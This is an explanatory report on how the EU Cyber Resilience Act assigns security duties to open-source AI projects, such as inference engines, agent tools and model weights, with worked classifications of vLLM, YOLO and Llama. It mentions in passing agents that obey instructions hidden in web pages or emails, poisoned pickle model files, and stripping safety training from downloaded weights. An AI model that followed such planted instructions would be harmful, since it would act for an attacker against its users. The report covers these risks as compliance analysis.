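# How open-source AI projects can absorb safety and regulatory obligations

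## Open-source AI software and the duties now placed on it

Open-source software has source code published under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, usually free of charge. Much of modern AI runs on it. Developers train models with open-source libraries, serve them to users through open-source engines, and connect them to email, files and web browsers with open-source agent tools. Companies also publish trained models for anyone to download. Some of these projects have the backing of a large company or a non-profit foundation, while others depend on a handful of people who work on them in the evenings.

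For decades, people who gave software away owed its users very little in law because their licences disclaimed all liability. Two EU laws now complicate this. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for software and connected hardware sold in the EU, and the AI Act sets duties for those who develop or deploy AI. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, advises them that the CRA applies mainly to manufacturers, meaning those who sell a finished product under their own name. Organisations that give open-source projects ongoing support have lighter duties. These duties all take effect during 2026 and 2027. Gregor Bransky, who works on open-source compliance standards, points out in MRMCD's *The CRA* (2026), the abstract of a talk at a German conference, that earlier rules on software supply chains left free projects alone.

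### The layers

Libraries for training and running models form the lowest layer. PyTorch, which many developers use to build and train models, belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, a non-profit under the Linux Foundation. The foundation also hosts DeepSpeed, which spreads training across many machines, and vLLM, which serves a model to many users at once, according to its *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* (2026). The University of California, Berkeley contributed vLLM. Developers made 4,415 recorded changes to PyTorch in the second quarter of 2026.

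Some inference software, which runs trained models, began outside universities and companies. Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary laptops, in March 2023. He wrote in its description that it "was hacked in an evening" and that he did not know whether it worked correctly (Willison, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, 2026). In February 2026 his company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models. Under the terms, the software stays open source and community-led, the same team maintains it, and Hugging Face supplies long-term resources (gihyo.jp, *llama.cpp開発を牽引してきたggml.aiがHugging Faceに合流*, 2026).

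Agent and orchestration frameworks sit above the libraries. An agent is a program that lets a model take actions, such as sending a message or editing a file, and orchestration software connects agents to tools and to one another. Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own device, as a weekend project in November 2025. By late August 2026 its page on the code-sharing site GitHub had about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and 81,000 forks (copies for separate development), according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). The Linux Foundation also runs the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which hosts such tools. It began with Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, Block's agent goose and OpenAI's AGENTS.md instruction format, and has since added A2A, a standard for communication between agents from different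 makers.

A trained model consists of its weights, which are learned numbers rather than source code. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run them. Alibaba's Qwen models passed 3 billion downloads in six months, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026), and other people have adapted them into more than 300,000 derivative models. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, warns in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that people who receive weights without the training data and code may be unable to audit or secure the model fully.

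Most people download weights from a model hub, and the dominant hub is Hugging Face. Its public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026). The Open Source Initiative notes that about 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, account for nearly half of all downloads. Without some threshold, a rule written with widely used models like Qwen in mind will also cover millions of uploads that hardly anybody uses.

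### Who does what

A contributor supplies code to a project but does not control its releases. A maintainer publishes the project and decides which changes go in and when to release a new version. Projects use these titles loosely, and Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project* notes that a maintainer may write only documentation. Access settings are a better guide to who controls a project. GitHub has five permission levels, which The Turing Way, a handbook for researchers, lists as read, triage, write, maintain and admin. Someone with read access can view the code and suggest changes, while an admin can also give others access.

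A foundation is a non-profit legal entity that hosts projects and may hold their money, trademarks and infrastructure. Its authority over projects varies. The PyTorch Foundation's hosted projects adopt its governance rules and receive operational support, while its ecosystem projects stay independent. Many projects have no foundation, since maintainers need a legal entity only if they handle money, according to Open Source Guides. Maintainers who want donations without setting up a legal entity can use a fiscal sponsor, a non-profit that accepts money for them, usually for a percentage.

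A model hub such as Hugging Face stores files, counts downloads and decides what may stay on its site, but it seldom has data on how people use the files afterward. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of who builds and uses open models, relies mainly on Hugging Face's download counts and on the derivatives that people register there. A copy running on a private server adds one download to those figures, but they don't record its later use.

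Downstream companies build the software into something they sell or use. They choose its purpose, write the instructions, sign the contracts and receive the complaints. Microsoft, for example, built its Scout agents on OpenClaw, and its engineers send improvements back to the project.

One person or company can hold several of these roles, and in OpenClaw they overlap. The project now has a US non-profit foundation with its own full-time staff, while Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, according to the foundation's launch announcement. Steinberger works at OpenAI, which is also a major donor. Red Hat, a software company, pays one of the core maintainers. A regulator who wrote to "OpenClaw" would reach the foundation, but the person who decides what goes into the next release works for another organisation.

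### "As is"

Almost every open-source licence has a paragraph disclaiming the authors' responsibility. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2016) explains the version that many projects use in *The MIT License, Line by Line*. The authors provide the software "as is", without any warranty, so they do not promise that it works or suits any purpose. They also accept no liability for damage, whether the claim is based on a contract or on a wrong such as negligence.

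Volunteers rely on this disclaimer because their liability would otherwise be unlimited. Someone who charges nothing for a library cannot set money aside against claims, and cannot limit who uses it or for what. James Bottomley, a Linux kernel developer, adds on the Hansen Partnership blog that an open-ended promise to fix every user's problems would not be sustainable. An early commercial answer came from Cygnus Support, founded in 1989, which sold support for free software whose developers promised none.

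Some maintainers also use the clause to set limits on their work. McQuaid argues in *Open Source Maintainers Owe You Nothing* that maintainers avoid burnout by accepting that they have no obligations to their users. Depierre (2022) applies the same reasoning in *I am not a supplier* to companies that send volunteers lists of security practices. He writes that a supplier has a business relationship with the buyer and he has none: "If you use this, I owe you nothing." He would happily become a supplier for a negotiated price and under a different licence.

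Few maintainers take this to mean that any conduct is acceptable. matklad (2023), in *Unless Explicitly Specified Otherwise, Open Source Software With Users Carries Moral Obligations*, agrees that maintainers may do nothing at all, but argues that those who publish software to users must not be actively hostile to them, for example by slipping in a backdoor. Volunteers can meet this minimal moral duty without any work, whereas the duties legislators have in mind take time.

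The clause also leaves customers with someone to turn to, because companies that sell products built on open-source code often give their own warranties (Mitchell, 2020, *Killjoy Warranties*). *Unsolved Security* (Mitchell, 2023) compares the open-source author to a shipping line. The buyer of a laptop with a faulty screen complains to the shop or the brand, not to the company that shipped it. The analogy works well for contracts but less well for repairs, because a shipping line cannot mend a screen, whereas a faulty library's author is often the person best placed to fix it.

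A private licence cannot override a statute. The Apache Software Foundation acknowledges this in its widely used *Apache License, Version 2.0*, where the disclaimer applies "unless required by applicable law". Bottomley, who wrote before legislators settled the CRA's final text, saw the act as an attempt to override no-warranty clauses. He proposed that licences should oblige companies selling in the EU to cover any liability that their sales bring on contributors. He also pointed to a UK case in which Tulip Trading, a company that said it had lost about US$4 billion in bitcoin, sued the developers of the bitcoin code for refusing to alter it. An appeal court decided only that the argument deserved a trial, but the disclaimer had not been enough to get the claim dismissed before then.

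### Security duties and safety duties

A security duty concerns a flaw that an attacker can exploit and a patch can fix. For example, Python's pickle, an older format for sharing model weights, allows a file to contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens it, so an attacker can upload a poisoned model and take over the computers of those who load it. Safetensors, another PyTorch Foundation project, avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of them. Usually the remedy is smaller than a new format. Someone reports the flaw, a maintainer corrects the code and publishes a new version, and everyone downstream installs it.

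Safety duties concern what a model or tool does, or what people can do with it. Suppose a published model competently helps someone write fraudulent emails. Its developer can train a more cautious version and upload it to the hub, and the hub can delete the old one, but neither step affects the copies people already have. With a family as popular as Qwen, no one can recall those copies and their derivatives. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove any caution the developer trained into it.

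The difference is partly that a company running a vulnerable library has a reason to update, since the flaw usually puts the company itself at risk, while the fraudster with the old model has good reason to keep it. Even so, many companies are slow to update.

The distinction is less clear for agents. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them. This is a security flaw by the definition above, since an attacker exploits it, but developers have so far only reduced the problem because the weakness lies in how models handle text. Default settings raise a similar difficulty, because a patch cannot settle how much freedom an assistant should have on its owner's computer. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that tightening the limits on what the agent could access drew complaints from users, while loosening them risked security incidents.

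### What it takes to carry a duty

This report uses its own test, which has no legal standing, to judge whether each party can carry a duty. A party passes if it controls the software, knows how people use it, has the time and money to do the work, and has a legal identity that can be held responsible.

Each of the four conditions prevents a different failure. Developers cannot fulfill a duty to change something they have no ability to change. If they cannot see how people use a tool, they do not know which uses need attention or whom to warn. Without enough time and money, they may not do the work when it is needed. A legal identity gives regulators someone to contact and injured customers someone to sue. An individual can fill this role, but only by putting personal savings and a home at risk, and only for as long as they stay interested in the project. All four conditions are matters of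 degree. They concern a developer's capacity to meet a duty, and who should pay for a harm is a separate question. A company that deliberately avoids learning what its customers do should not benefit from its ignorance.

Imagine a library that reads model files into memory. Three volunteers in three countries maintain it under the MIT licence, each for about four hours a week. They have no company, foundation or bank account. The package site shows two million downloads a month.

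A researcher emails the three volunteers about a flaw that lets a malformed file crash the program and run an attacker's code. Any of them can fix the code and publish a release that evening. But they know little about the library's users. They can post a notice, but they cannot call a hospital whose software supplier built the library into a diagnostic tool, because they have never heard of the hospital or the supplier. Twelve hours a week is enough to handle this report, but not ten reports at once, or a deadline that falls while one volunteer is on holiday and another has a newborn. If a law requires someone to notify an authority within a day, one of them must sign as a private person. The Linux Foundation's guidance on the CRA does not cover projects like this one and advises communities without a formal legal entity to consult their own lawyers.

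The three volunteers can reasonably take on a duty to accept reports, fix what they can and announce the fix. The hospital's supplier is better placed to promise a response time or vouch for the finished tool, because it knows how the tool is used, has the income and signed the contract. The supplier can also repair the library itself, since the licence lets anyone change the code, but its private repair won't help other users until the volunteers accept it into the original library.

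Suppose somebody uses the same library to run a model that writes scam messages. The volunteers did not make the model and cannot withdraw their code, because the standard text in SPDX's *MIT License* lets anyone use the software "without restriction". They cannot detect the use either, since loading a scammer's model looks the same as loading any other. A grant would fund more hours of work, and a foundation could give them a legal identity. Both would help a good deal with the next security flaw, but neither would give them any control over the scammer's computer.

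## How the Cyber Resilience Act sorts open-source projects

The three volunteers who maintain that imaginary library have no duties under the CRA. A company that published the same library free of charge would probably have a few, and a company that sold it would have the full set. The duties depend on who publishes the software and whether the publisher earns money from it, not on its two million monthly downloads.

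### From the 2022 proposal to the 2024 text

The regulation that the European Commission proposed in September 2022 was meant to exempt open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But it treated charging for technical support as a sign of such an activity, and many small projects fund themselves by selling support. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, a review for the French site LinuxFr.org, identifies commercial activity as the main point of dispute. In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe, the Open Source Initiative and other organisations complained in an open letter that legislators had heard too little from open-source developers. Van Gulik, in *Update on EU Software Regulation*, recalls two years of objections from the Apache Software Foundation, where he heads public affairs, and from many other organisations. He expected the new rules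 to override most of the disclaimers in open-source licences.

Legislators changed the text of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) so that charging for support counts as commercial only if the price exceeds actual costs, and supplying open-source software without monetising it does not count at all. They also created a new category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that support such software without selling it. The Eclipse Foundation writes that this category came out of long discussions between legislators and the open-source community. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU's Cyber Resilience Act* quotes the foundation's director, Mike Milinkovich, as saying that "the open source community was listened to".

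On 27 July 2026 the Commission published guidance on how it interprets the act (C(2026) 5252). The guidance contains 67 worked examples and is not binding, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* acknowledges. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means, though national authorities will probably follow the Commission until the court rules. Commentators disagree about whether the guidance still needs formal adoption. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* describes an approved text that awaits adoption in all EU languages, while Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a consultancy's briefing, reports that no further approval is necessary.

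The worked examples below come from the European Commission's consultation draft of March 2026, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026). According to the law firm Orrick's account of the final version, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the rules on responsibility, paid editions, support and donations are the same, but the definition of open source is wider.

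### Is it open source?

The act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary of the final guidance by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an app installed on a phone is a product, but a web application that people reach only through a browser is not, unless it supports the working of another product. A chatbot is therefore usually outside the act when offered on a website, but can be covered when offered as a desktop program.

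Software that counts as a product is free and open-source under the Act only if its licence gives everyone the right to access, use, modify and redistribute it, and its publisher shares the source code openly. The Commission does not list the licences that qualify, but it requires both conditions, so an open-source licence alone is not enough. In the March draft, a company that gave its code only to paying customers failed the test even if the licence allowed those customers to redistribute it.

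That reading worried companies that send their changes to open-source code back to the original project but have no public site of their own. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* (2026) reports that the Commission answered this concern, and Orrick adds that code may be publicly available upstream or downstream. A company whose changes are public in the original project would therefore seem to qualify. Code that a contractor writes for one client and never publishes still does not qualify. Fermigier explains that a contractor who delivers such code under its own name is its manufacturer, even if the contract puts the code under an open-source licence.

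Software that fails this test loses the open-source exemptions and falls under the ordinary product rules. Those rules can cover free software, because the European Union (2024) defines a manufacturer as someone who develops a product and markets it under their own name or trademark, "whether for payment, monetisation or free of charge". Coverage depends on whether the software is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which the Commission judges case by case from the regularity of the supply, the nature of the product and the supplier's intentions. A hobbyist who uploads a program under a home-made licence is unlikely to be engaged in commercial activity, but a large company that does the same may well be.

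### Who is responsible for it?

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a person or organisation can have duties only for software that is their responsibility. The Commission considers software the responsibility of whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution, and it calls them maintainers. Contributors, who lack that control, have no duties.

The European Commission writes that permission to add code to a project is not enough to make someone responsible for it. GitHub's permission levels are therefore a useful guide to who can change a project, but they don't settle who is responsible for it. An engineer who can approve changes to a library used in their employer's product remains a contributor if others decide on the library's releases. The employer does not become responsible for the library's compliance either, but it must still check the library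 before building it in, as companies that use open-source components are required to do.

The test is easy to apply to one person with one repository, but harder when one party publishes the software and another controls it. OpenClaw's foundation gives the project a legal home, while Peter Steinberger makes the technical decisions. The foundation might be the publisher and Steinberger the person in control, but the Commission's description requires both publication and control. The Eclipse Foundation makes a related complaint that the act assumes stewards impose policies on projects, when many projects write their own security policies and rely on the steward for coordination and infrastructure.

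### Does the publisher place it on the market?

A publisher places software on the market by supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. For open-source software, the test for commercial activity is whether the publisher monetises it. GitHub's *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that developers who intend to monetise their software are likely to be manufacturers. The Commission's examples show that "monetise" is a broad term.

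Under the Cyber Resilience Act, charging for the software or some of its features makes its supply commercial. Selling an edition with technical assistance or better performance does too, even if a free edition does the same job.

**Other products and services.** A free program can be commercial if people can buy other products or services through it. The Commission's examples are a marketplace app through which users buy goods, and a free VPN (a tool that routes internet traffic through a private connection) whose users can pay for extra servers. An open-source assistant that offers paid access to its publisher's hosted models would be in much the same position as the VPN.

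**Personal data.** A publisher also places software on the market if it makes providing personal data a condition of use, unless the data serves only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The Commission gives the example of a free fitness app that requires users to accept targeted advertising. Data collection is not a condition of use if users can refuse it.

Selling support separately does not make free software commercial, as long as anyone can download and install the software without paying. The Commission is more lenient with individuals, who may even sell support as part of a package with the software if the price only covers their costs, including reasonable living expenses. A business that helps customers install somebody else's software does not place it on the market unless it substantially modifies the software.

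**Donations.** According to recital 15, part of the act's introductory text, taking donations above the cost of developing and providing the software may indicate a commercial activity. The next sentence, which is hard to reconcile with the first, adds that accepting donations "without the intention of making a profit" is not one. Suppose a developer spends €500 a year on servers and receives €60,000 in donations. Under the first sentence alone, her project might count as commercial. But the Commission counts her reasonable living expenses as a cost, accepts that donations go up and down, and does not treat a donation link as evidence of a profit motive, even if the money exceeds her costs.

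Donations do count when they work as a price. The European Commission gives the example of a publisher who offers new releases and security updates only to donors. In another, the source code is open to all, but only donors receive the ready-to-run program, regular updates and guaranteed security fixes. Both publishers are manufacturers. Ordinary community perks for donors are acceptable, but not perks that amount to contractual benefits. A publisher who organises donations to make a steady profit, beyond fair pay for contributors, may also become a manufacturer.

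Grants, sponsorship, bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) and paid development work do not make open-source software commercial. If a company pays a developer to add a feature, and the developer publishes the result for everyone, neither has placed the software on the market. Regular releases do not make a project commercial either, nor does its use in other companies' products.

Under an exception for non-profits, an organisation that spends all its earnings, after costs, on non-profit aims does not place its open-source software on the market, even if it makes money from the software. The Commission's example is a browser that earns money from search engine partnerships, much like Mozilla's Firefox. A footnote in the draft extends the exception to non-profits that sell a paid edition.

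### Is there a steward, or nobody?

Software that nobody places on the market may still have a steward. A steward must be a legal person, such as a company, foundation or association, not an individual. It must have the purpose of supporting a specific open-source product systematically and over time, and it must ensure the product's viability. A steward has much lighter duties than a manufacturer.

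Software can have a steward only if it also meets the act's condition of being "intended for commercial activities", as with a component that companies build into products they sell. Under recital 19, a component meets this condition if manufacturers that use it also contribute regularly to its development or regularly help to pay for it, so the publisher's plans alone do not decide the matter. A project that a foundation started for researchers could come under the steward rules a few years later because of corporate contributors.

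The European Commission decides project by project whether an organisation is a steward. A foundation may be the steward of a library that it supports with staff and infrastructure, but have no duties for another project whose files it only hosts. Companies can be stewards too. In one example, a company publishes a free JavaScript library for building user interfaces and also uses it in a product it sells. The company is the manufacturer of the product and the steward of the library.

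It remains unclear when support is sustained enough to count. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, asked the Commission to exempt organisations that give only incidental support, but the final guidance does not exempt them. A university that pays for a project's website and hosts an annual meeting cannot be sure whether it qualifies.

Recital 20 of the Cyber Resilience Act exempts those who only host software on open repositories, package managers or collaboration platforms from the act's duties, unless they supply it commercially themselves. In the Commission's example, a developer publishes a library on a public package site, and neither the developer nor the site has duties. The same rule covers GitHub and Hugging Face for files that other people upload.

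Heise's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that most open-source projects have no steward, according to the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group, which the Eclipse Foundation hosts. Individuals or loose groups write them. For these projects, the act relies entirely on the companies that build the software into products they sell.

### Free editions of paid software

Many software companies publish a free "community" edition and sell a fuller one to businesses. The Commission treats the two as different products, even if their code is almost identical. The company is the manufacturer of the paid edition but only the steward of the free one, which it does not monetise. An individual who publishes both is also the manufacturer of the paid edition, but has no duties for the free one. Orrick confirms that this distinction between companies and individuals is in the final guidance.

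The distinction follows from the rule that a steward must be a legal person. If a developer sets up a company to protect her house from lawsuits, the company is probably a steward, even though her code, her users and the hours she has available are the same as before.

The legal basis for the split is also weaker than the guidance suggests. In English, the act defines a steward as "a legal person, other than a manufacturer". Taken literally, this bars any company that sells one product from being the steward of another. Fermigier points out that the French version has "autre que le fabricant", meaning "other than *the* manufacturer". Under that wording, a company can be the manufacturer of one product and the steward of another, but cannot be both for the same product. The EU's 24 language versions have equal force, so neither wording prevails automatically. Fermigier concludes that the Commission's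 guidance, which it can revise, grants companies something that no version of the act provides.

The Commission can reasonably reply that if the free and paid editions really are two products, the French wording allows a company to have a different role for each. The weak point is the claim that nearly identical code makes two products. A court that rejected this claim might decide that the company had placed the free edition on the market too, and so had all the duties of a manufacturer. A court that accepted it but read the English text literally would leave the free edition with neither a manufacturer nor a steward. Companies that rely on the guidance take a small risk of either outcome.

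### Four AI projects

No authority or court has ruled on the four projects below. These unofficial classifications come from applying the Commission's tests to public facts about each project, and other facts could change them.

**vLLM, a foundation's inference engine.** vLLM is open source because it has an Apache licence and its code is public. It is harder to say who is responsible for it, because the PyTorch Foundation hosts the project under its governance rules, while the project's own maintainers review code and prepare releases. Many of those maintainers work for companies that sell AI products. Nobody charges for vLLM itself, so the public version has no manufacturer. Companies build it into their products and pay engineers to improve it, which satisfies the condition about commercial use.

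The Commission's closest example to vLLM is a software development kit that a non-profit publishes using membership fees and developers employed by its members. The non-profit is the kit's steward, and the members are not responsible for it. vLLM's steward is therefore probably the PyTorch Foundation or its parent, the Linux Foundation, and their lawyers would have to work out which one answers to the authorities. Red Hat sells an inference server built on vLLM and is the manufacturer of that server. A cloud company that runs vLLM on its own machines and sells only the model's answers does not supply a product under the act, unless its service supports such a product.

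**Ultralytics YOLO, a company's library with a paid edition.** Ultralytics publishes a library for training and running YOLO models, which detect objects in images. The free edition is released under the AGPL, an open-source licence. Anyone who distributes software built on the library, or lets people use a modified version over a network, must publish the source code of their version on the same terms. Businesses that want to keep their code private buy an enterprise licence. Under the Act, Ultralytics is the manufacturer of the software it sells with that licence.

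The status of the free edition is less certain. Ultralytics recommends it to students, researchers and enthusiasts and directs commercial users to the paid licence, so its lawyers could argue that the free edition is not "intended for commercial activities" and has no steward. But the AGPL allows commercial use, and the March draft makes companies stewards of their community editions without discussing this point. Ultralytics would be wise to assume that it is the steward. The Commission's idea of two products also fits this case poorly, because a paying customer and a student may have the same files and differ only in their contracts. In practice, free users benefit because the security fixes that Ultralytics makes for its customers go into the same public code.

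**text-generation-webui, one developer's tool with donations.** A developer who uses the name oobabooga publishes this program and controls its releases. It gives people a browser window for running language models on their own computers, and it is also under the AGPL. The developer has invited donations through Ko-fi, but anyone can download the program without donating. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave the developer a grant, which counts as outside funding and doesn't change how the act treats the program. The program has no manufacturer or steward, and its author has no duties under the act.

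The result would change if the developer gave ready-to-run versions only to donors, since that would amount to charging for them. It could also change if a company took over the project, though a tool that hobbyists run at home may not meet the condition about commercial use. Without such a change, a market surveillance authority that learned of a serious flaw could ask the developer for help but could not require it.

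**Llama 3.3** is a text model that Meta released in December 2024 under its own licence. The licence bans a list of harmful uses and requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to ask Meta for separate permission. Meta has called its Llama models open source, but the act requires a licence that grants all the rights to use, modify and redistribute. The March draft refers to use "without undue restriction", so someone might argue that a ban on crime is not undue, but that argument does not justify requiring separate permission from particular companies because of their size.

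Without the open-source exemptions, the ordinary rules apply. If model weights are software, Meta is probably the manufacturer of Llama 3.3, because it is a business that regularly releases models under its own brand, and it can act commercially without charging. The practical effect would be limited for now. The manufacturer's main duties begin on 11 December 2027, and a product already on the market by then has to meet them only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. However, reporting duties have applied to older products since 11 September 2026.

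A developer that adds a restriction for safety can therefore increase its own legal burden. A company that released the same weights under the Apache licence, with no conditions on use, would have a claim to the lighter steward rules. How well such restrictions prevent misuse is a separate question, which concerns model hubs and volunteer communities as well as companies.

### Are model weights software?

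The classification of Llama depends on whether model weights count as software, which the legislators did not address directly. Under the act's definition, software has to consist of computer code. The European Commission explains in its draft that computer code can generally mean machine code, which a processor executes, or source code, which people write in a programming language. Both are sets of instructions. Weights are numbers that a separate program, such as llama.cpp, multiplies with the user's input to produce an answer, so on this reading a file of weights is data. Recital 17 gives this reading some support because it refers to "software and data" as two things that people may share openly.

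The line is harder to draw in practice. A pickle file can contain hidden instructions, which are computer code, whereas a safetensors file contains none. Developers also often upload a model together with Python files that define its structure. If the file format determined whether the act applied, a developer could avoid the act by converting a file, though doing so would also remove the most obvious security flaw.

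The argument for calling weights software is that they determine how a chatbot behaves, much as code determines how an ordinary program behaves, and that attackers exploit that behaviour. Anyone who accepts this argument would then have to decide what counts as the source code. It could be the weights themselves, because developers usually adapt a model by training it further from its published weights rather than rebuilding it from scratch. It could also be the training code and data, from which the developer produced the weights, just as a programmer produces a finished program from source code. The Open Source Initiative's warning that recipients may be unable to audit weights fully without the training code and data supports the second answer.

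The choice matters a lot to companies that release models free of charge. The table compares Llama 3.3 with one of Alibaba's Apache-licensed Qwen models, assuming that neither Meta nor Alibaba charges for the download.

| Reading | Qwen model, Apache licence | Llama 3.3, Meta's own licence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are data | Outside the act on its own | Outside the act on its own |
| Weights are software and serve as their own source code | Open source; Alibaba may be the steward | Not open source; Meta is probably the manufacturer |
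| Weights are software, and their source is the training code and data | Not open source unless Alibaba publishes both; otherwise Alibaba is probably the manufacturer | Not open source; Meta is probably the manufacturer |

Treating weights as data fits the act's wording best. Under this reading, a company that sells a product containing a model must still assess the security of the whole product, including the model's effect on it. But if an attacker found a reliable way to make a popular model leak its users' files, the company that trained the model would have no duty under the CRA to report or fix the weakness unless it also sold a product containing that model.

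The steward category would fit models poorly in any case. It is designed for publishers that support a product over several years, but developers of open models more often release a new model than repair an old one. A company that published a model and then stopped maintaining it might not count as giving it sustained support, which would leave the model without a steward.

Individuals who upload adapted models and earn nothing from them have less reason to worry, because they are hardly engaged in a commercial activity, whichever reading is correct. Those who give paying subscribers early or exclusive access to their models cannot be so sure, because they are charging for software under either of the readings that treat weights as software.

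Orrick reports that the Commission may issue further guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act interact. The AI Act's rules for open models do not use the CRA's definition of open source.

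## What an open-source steward must do

The PyTorch Foundation or its parent is probably the steward of vLLM, and Ultralytics is probably the steward of its own free edition. Both would come under Article 24 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which Springlex's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) reproduces. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the national authorities that enforce the act, and report certain attacks, but it has no duty to fix a flaw itself.

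### The security policy

Paragraph 1 requires a steward to "put in place and document in a verifiable manner" a cybersecurity policy. The policy must encourage the software's developers to write secure code and handle vulnerabilities well, including by documenting and repairing them. It must also promote sharing information about flaws within the open-source community and encourage developers to report flaws to the authorities voluntarily. The paragraph uses the word "foster", so a steward must show that it encourages these practices but does not have to guarantee the resulting code.

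The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation project, publishes a playbook for stewards that reduces the paragraph to a text file called security.md, kept with the project's code, and a process for reporting flaws. The file should at least name the software it covers and give a working contact, preferably a private one. It may also tell people how quickly to expect a reply, how long the project supports each version, and what the project regards as a vulnerability. AI projects have particular reason to define what counts as a vulnerability. The maintainers of an agent tool could explain whether they consider it a flaw if the tool follows hidden instructions on a web page, and the maintainers of an inference engine could warn users that loading model files from strangers is unsafe.

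The security policy must cover secure development and voluntary reporting, so a file containing only an email address would not be enough. In *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, a post for the Eclipse Foundation, Rybczynska (2025) warns that the act's idea of a security policy differs from the one projects have used for years. Even well-run projects may therefore have to add to their existing files.

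The Eclipse Foundation complains that the act expects stewards to impose policies on projects. Paragraph 1 partly addresses this by requiring the policy to take into account the steward's "specific nature" and its legal and organisational arrangements. A foundation whose projects govern themselves could publish a common minimum and let each project write the rest. No authority has yet had to decide whether that is enough, and the foundation would still have little evidence of compliance if its maintainers ignored the minimum.

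The policy covers only cybersecurity. If someone uses a steward's library to run a model that writes scam messages, Article 24 does not require the steward to act.

### Cooperation with authorities

Under paragraph 2, a steward must cooperate when a market surveillance authority asks for help reducing the security risks of open-source software. If the authority gives its reasons, the steward must also hand over its security policy in a language the authority easily understands.

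Most of the preparation is clerical. OpenSSF's *The CRA Stewards One Pager* tells organisations to first identify which legal person is the steward of each project, then publish the steward's name and contact details. Identifying the steward takes some thought in a group like the Linux Foundation, which contains many foundations. The longer playbook also recommends appointing a contact person for authorities, keeping an up-to-date description of the steward's role in each project, and recording important exchanges.

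The limits on what an authority may ask for are less clear. In OpenSSF's narrow reading, an authority may ask a steward to explain its role, show its policy, and prove that it sent any reports it owed and warned users. Under this reading, the authority may not demand a software bill of materials (a machine-readable list of components), a risk assessment or evidence of secure development practices, because only manufacturers owe those.

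OpenSSF is right that Article 24 does not mention the manufacturers' documents. But paragraph 1 requires a verifiable policy on secure development, and an authority could reasonably ask how the steward had applied it. The duty to cooperate also covers more than supplying documents. If a flaw in vLLM put hospitals at risk, an authority might ask which versions contained the flaw and when to expect a fix, and a steward that knew the answers would find it hard to justify withholding them. OpenSSF belongs to an organisation that is likely to be the steward of many projects, so it has an interest in a narrow reading of these duties. Its practical advice is more accommodating. When part of a request exceeds the legal limit, it advises the steward to supply the rest, explain the limit, and direct the authority to the companies that sell products containing the software.

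A steward with staff in several countries may not know which authority it answers to. Heise reports that the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group lists this among the questions it could not answer in its white paper on stewards. The national authorities now have a coordination group for the act, chaired by Germany's federal cybersecurity office, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026). That group would be the natural place to settle such cases.

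### Which attacks a steward must report

Paragraph 3 gives stewards some of the duties that manufacturers have under Article 14 to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. An actively exploited vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker has used, according to reliable evidence. A severe incident threatens sensitive data or important functions, or could put malicious code into the software or its users' systems. For example, the theft of the key a project uses to sign its releases is a severe incident even if the code contains no flaw.

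A steward must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in developing the software, and severe incidents to the extent that they affect systems it provides for that development. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives stewards the same 24-hour, 72-hour and final reporting deadlines as manufacturers.

The European Commission interprets "to the extent that" based on the kind of support a steward gives, which results in a three-level scheme. The Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group has adopted this scheme in version 2.0 of its white paper, according to Rico's *Update to the Stewards white paper*.

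| What the steward provides | Exploited flaw in the software | Severe incident in the steward's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Branding, governance rules, events, donations | No report required | Does not arise, since it provides no systems |
| Also code repositories, build systems or signing keys | No report required | Must report and inform users |
| Also developers, code review, release management or security fixes | Must report and, where appropriate, inform users | Must report and inform users |

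**Branding, events and donations.** A foundation might own the name of an agent framework, run its annual conference and pass on donations. If a researcher emails the foundation proof that criminals are exploiting a flaw in the framework, it has no duty to tell the authorities, because it takes no part in development. Under the Commission's March draft, it should still pass the information to the maintainers, in line with its security policy, and consider a voluntary report. Companies that sell products containing the vulnerable code have their own reporting duties.

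**Repositories and build systems.** Suppose the foundation also hosts the framework's code and runs the servers that turn it into installable packages. If an attacker breaks into one of those servers and slips malicious code into a release, the foundation must report the attack and inform users, perhaps only through a general announcement. If criminals instead exploit an ordinary flaw in the framework, the foundation still has no duty to report it. This division is sensible because the foundation controls its servers but not the code that other people write.

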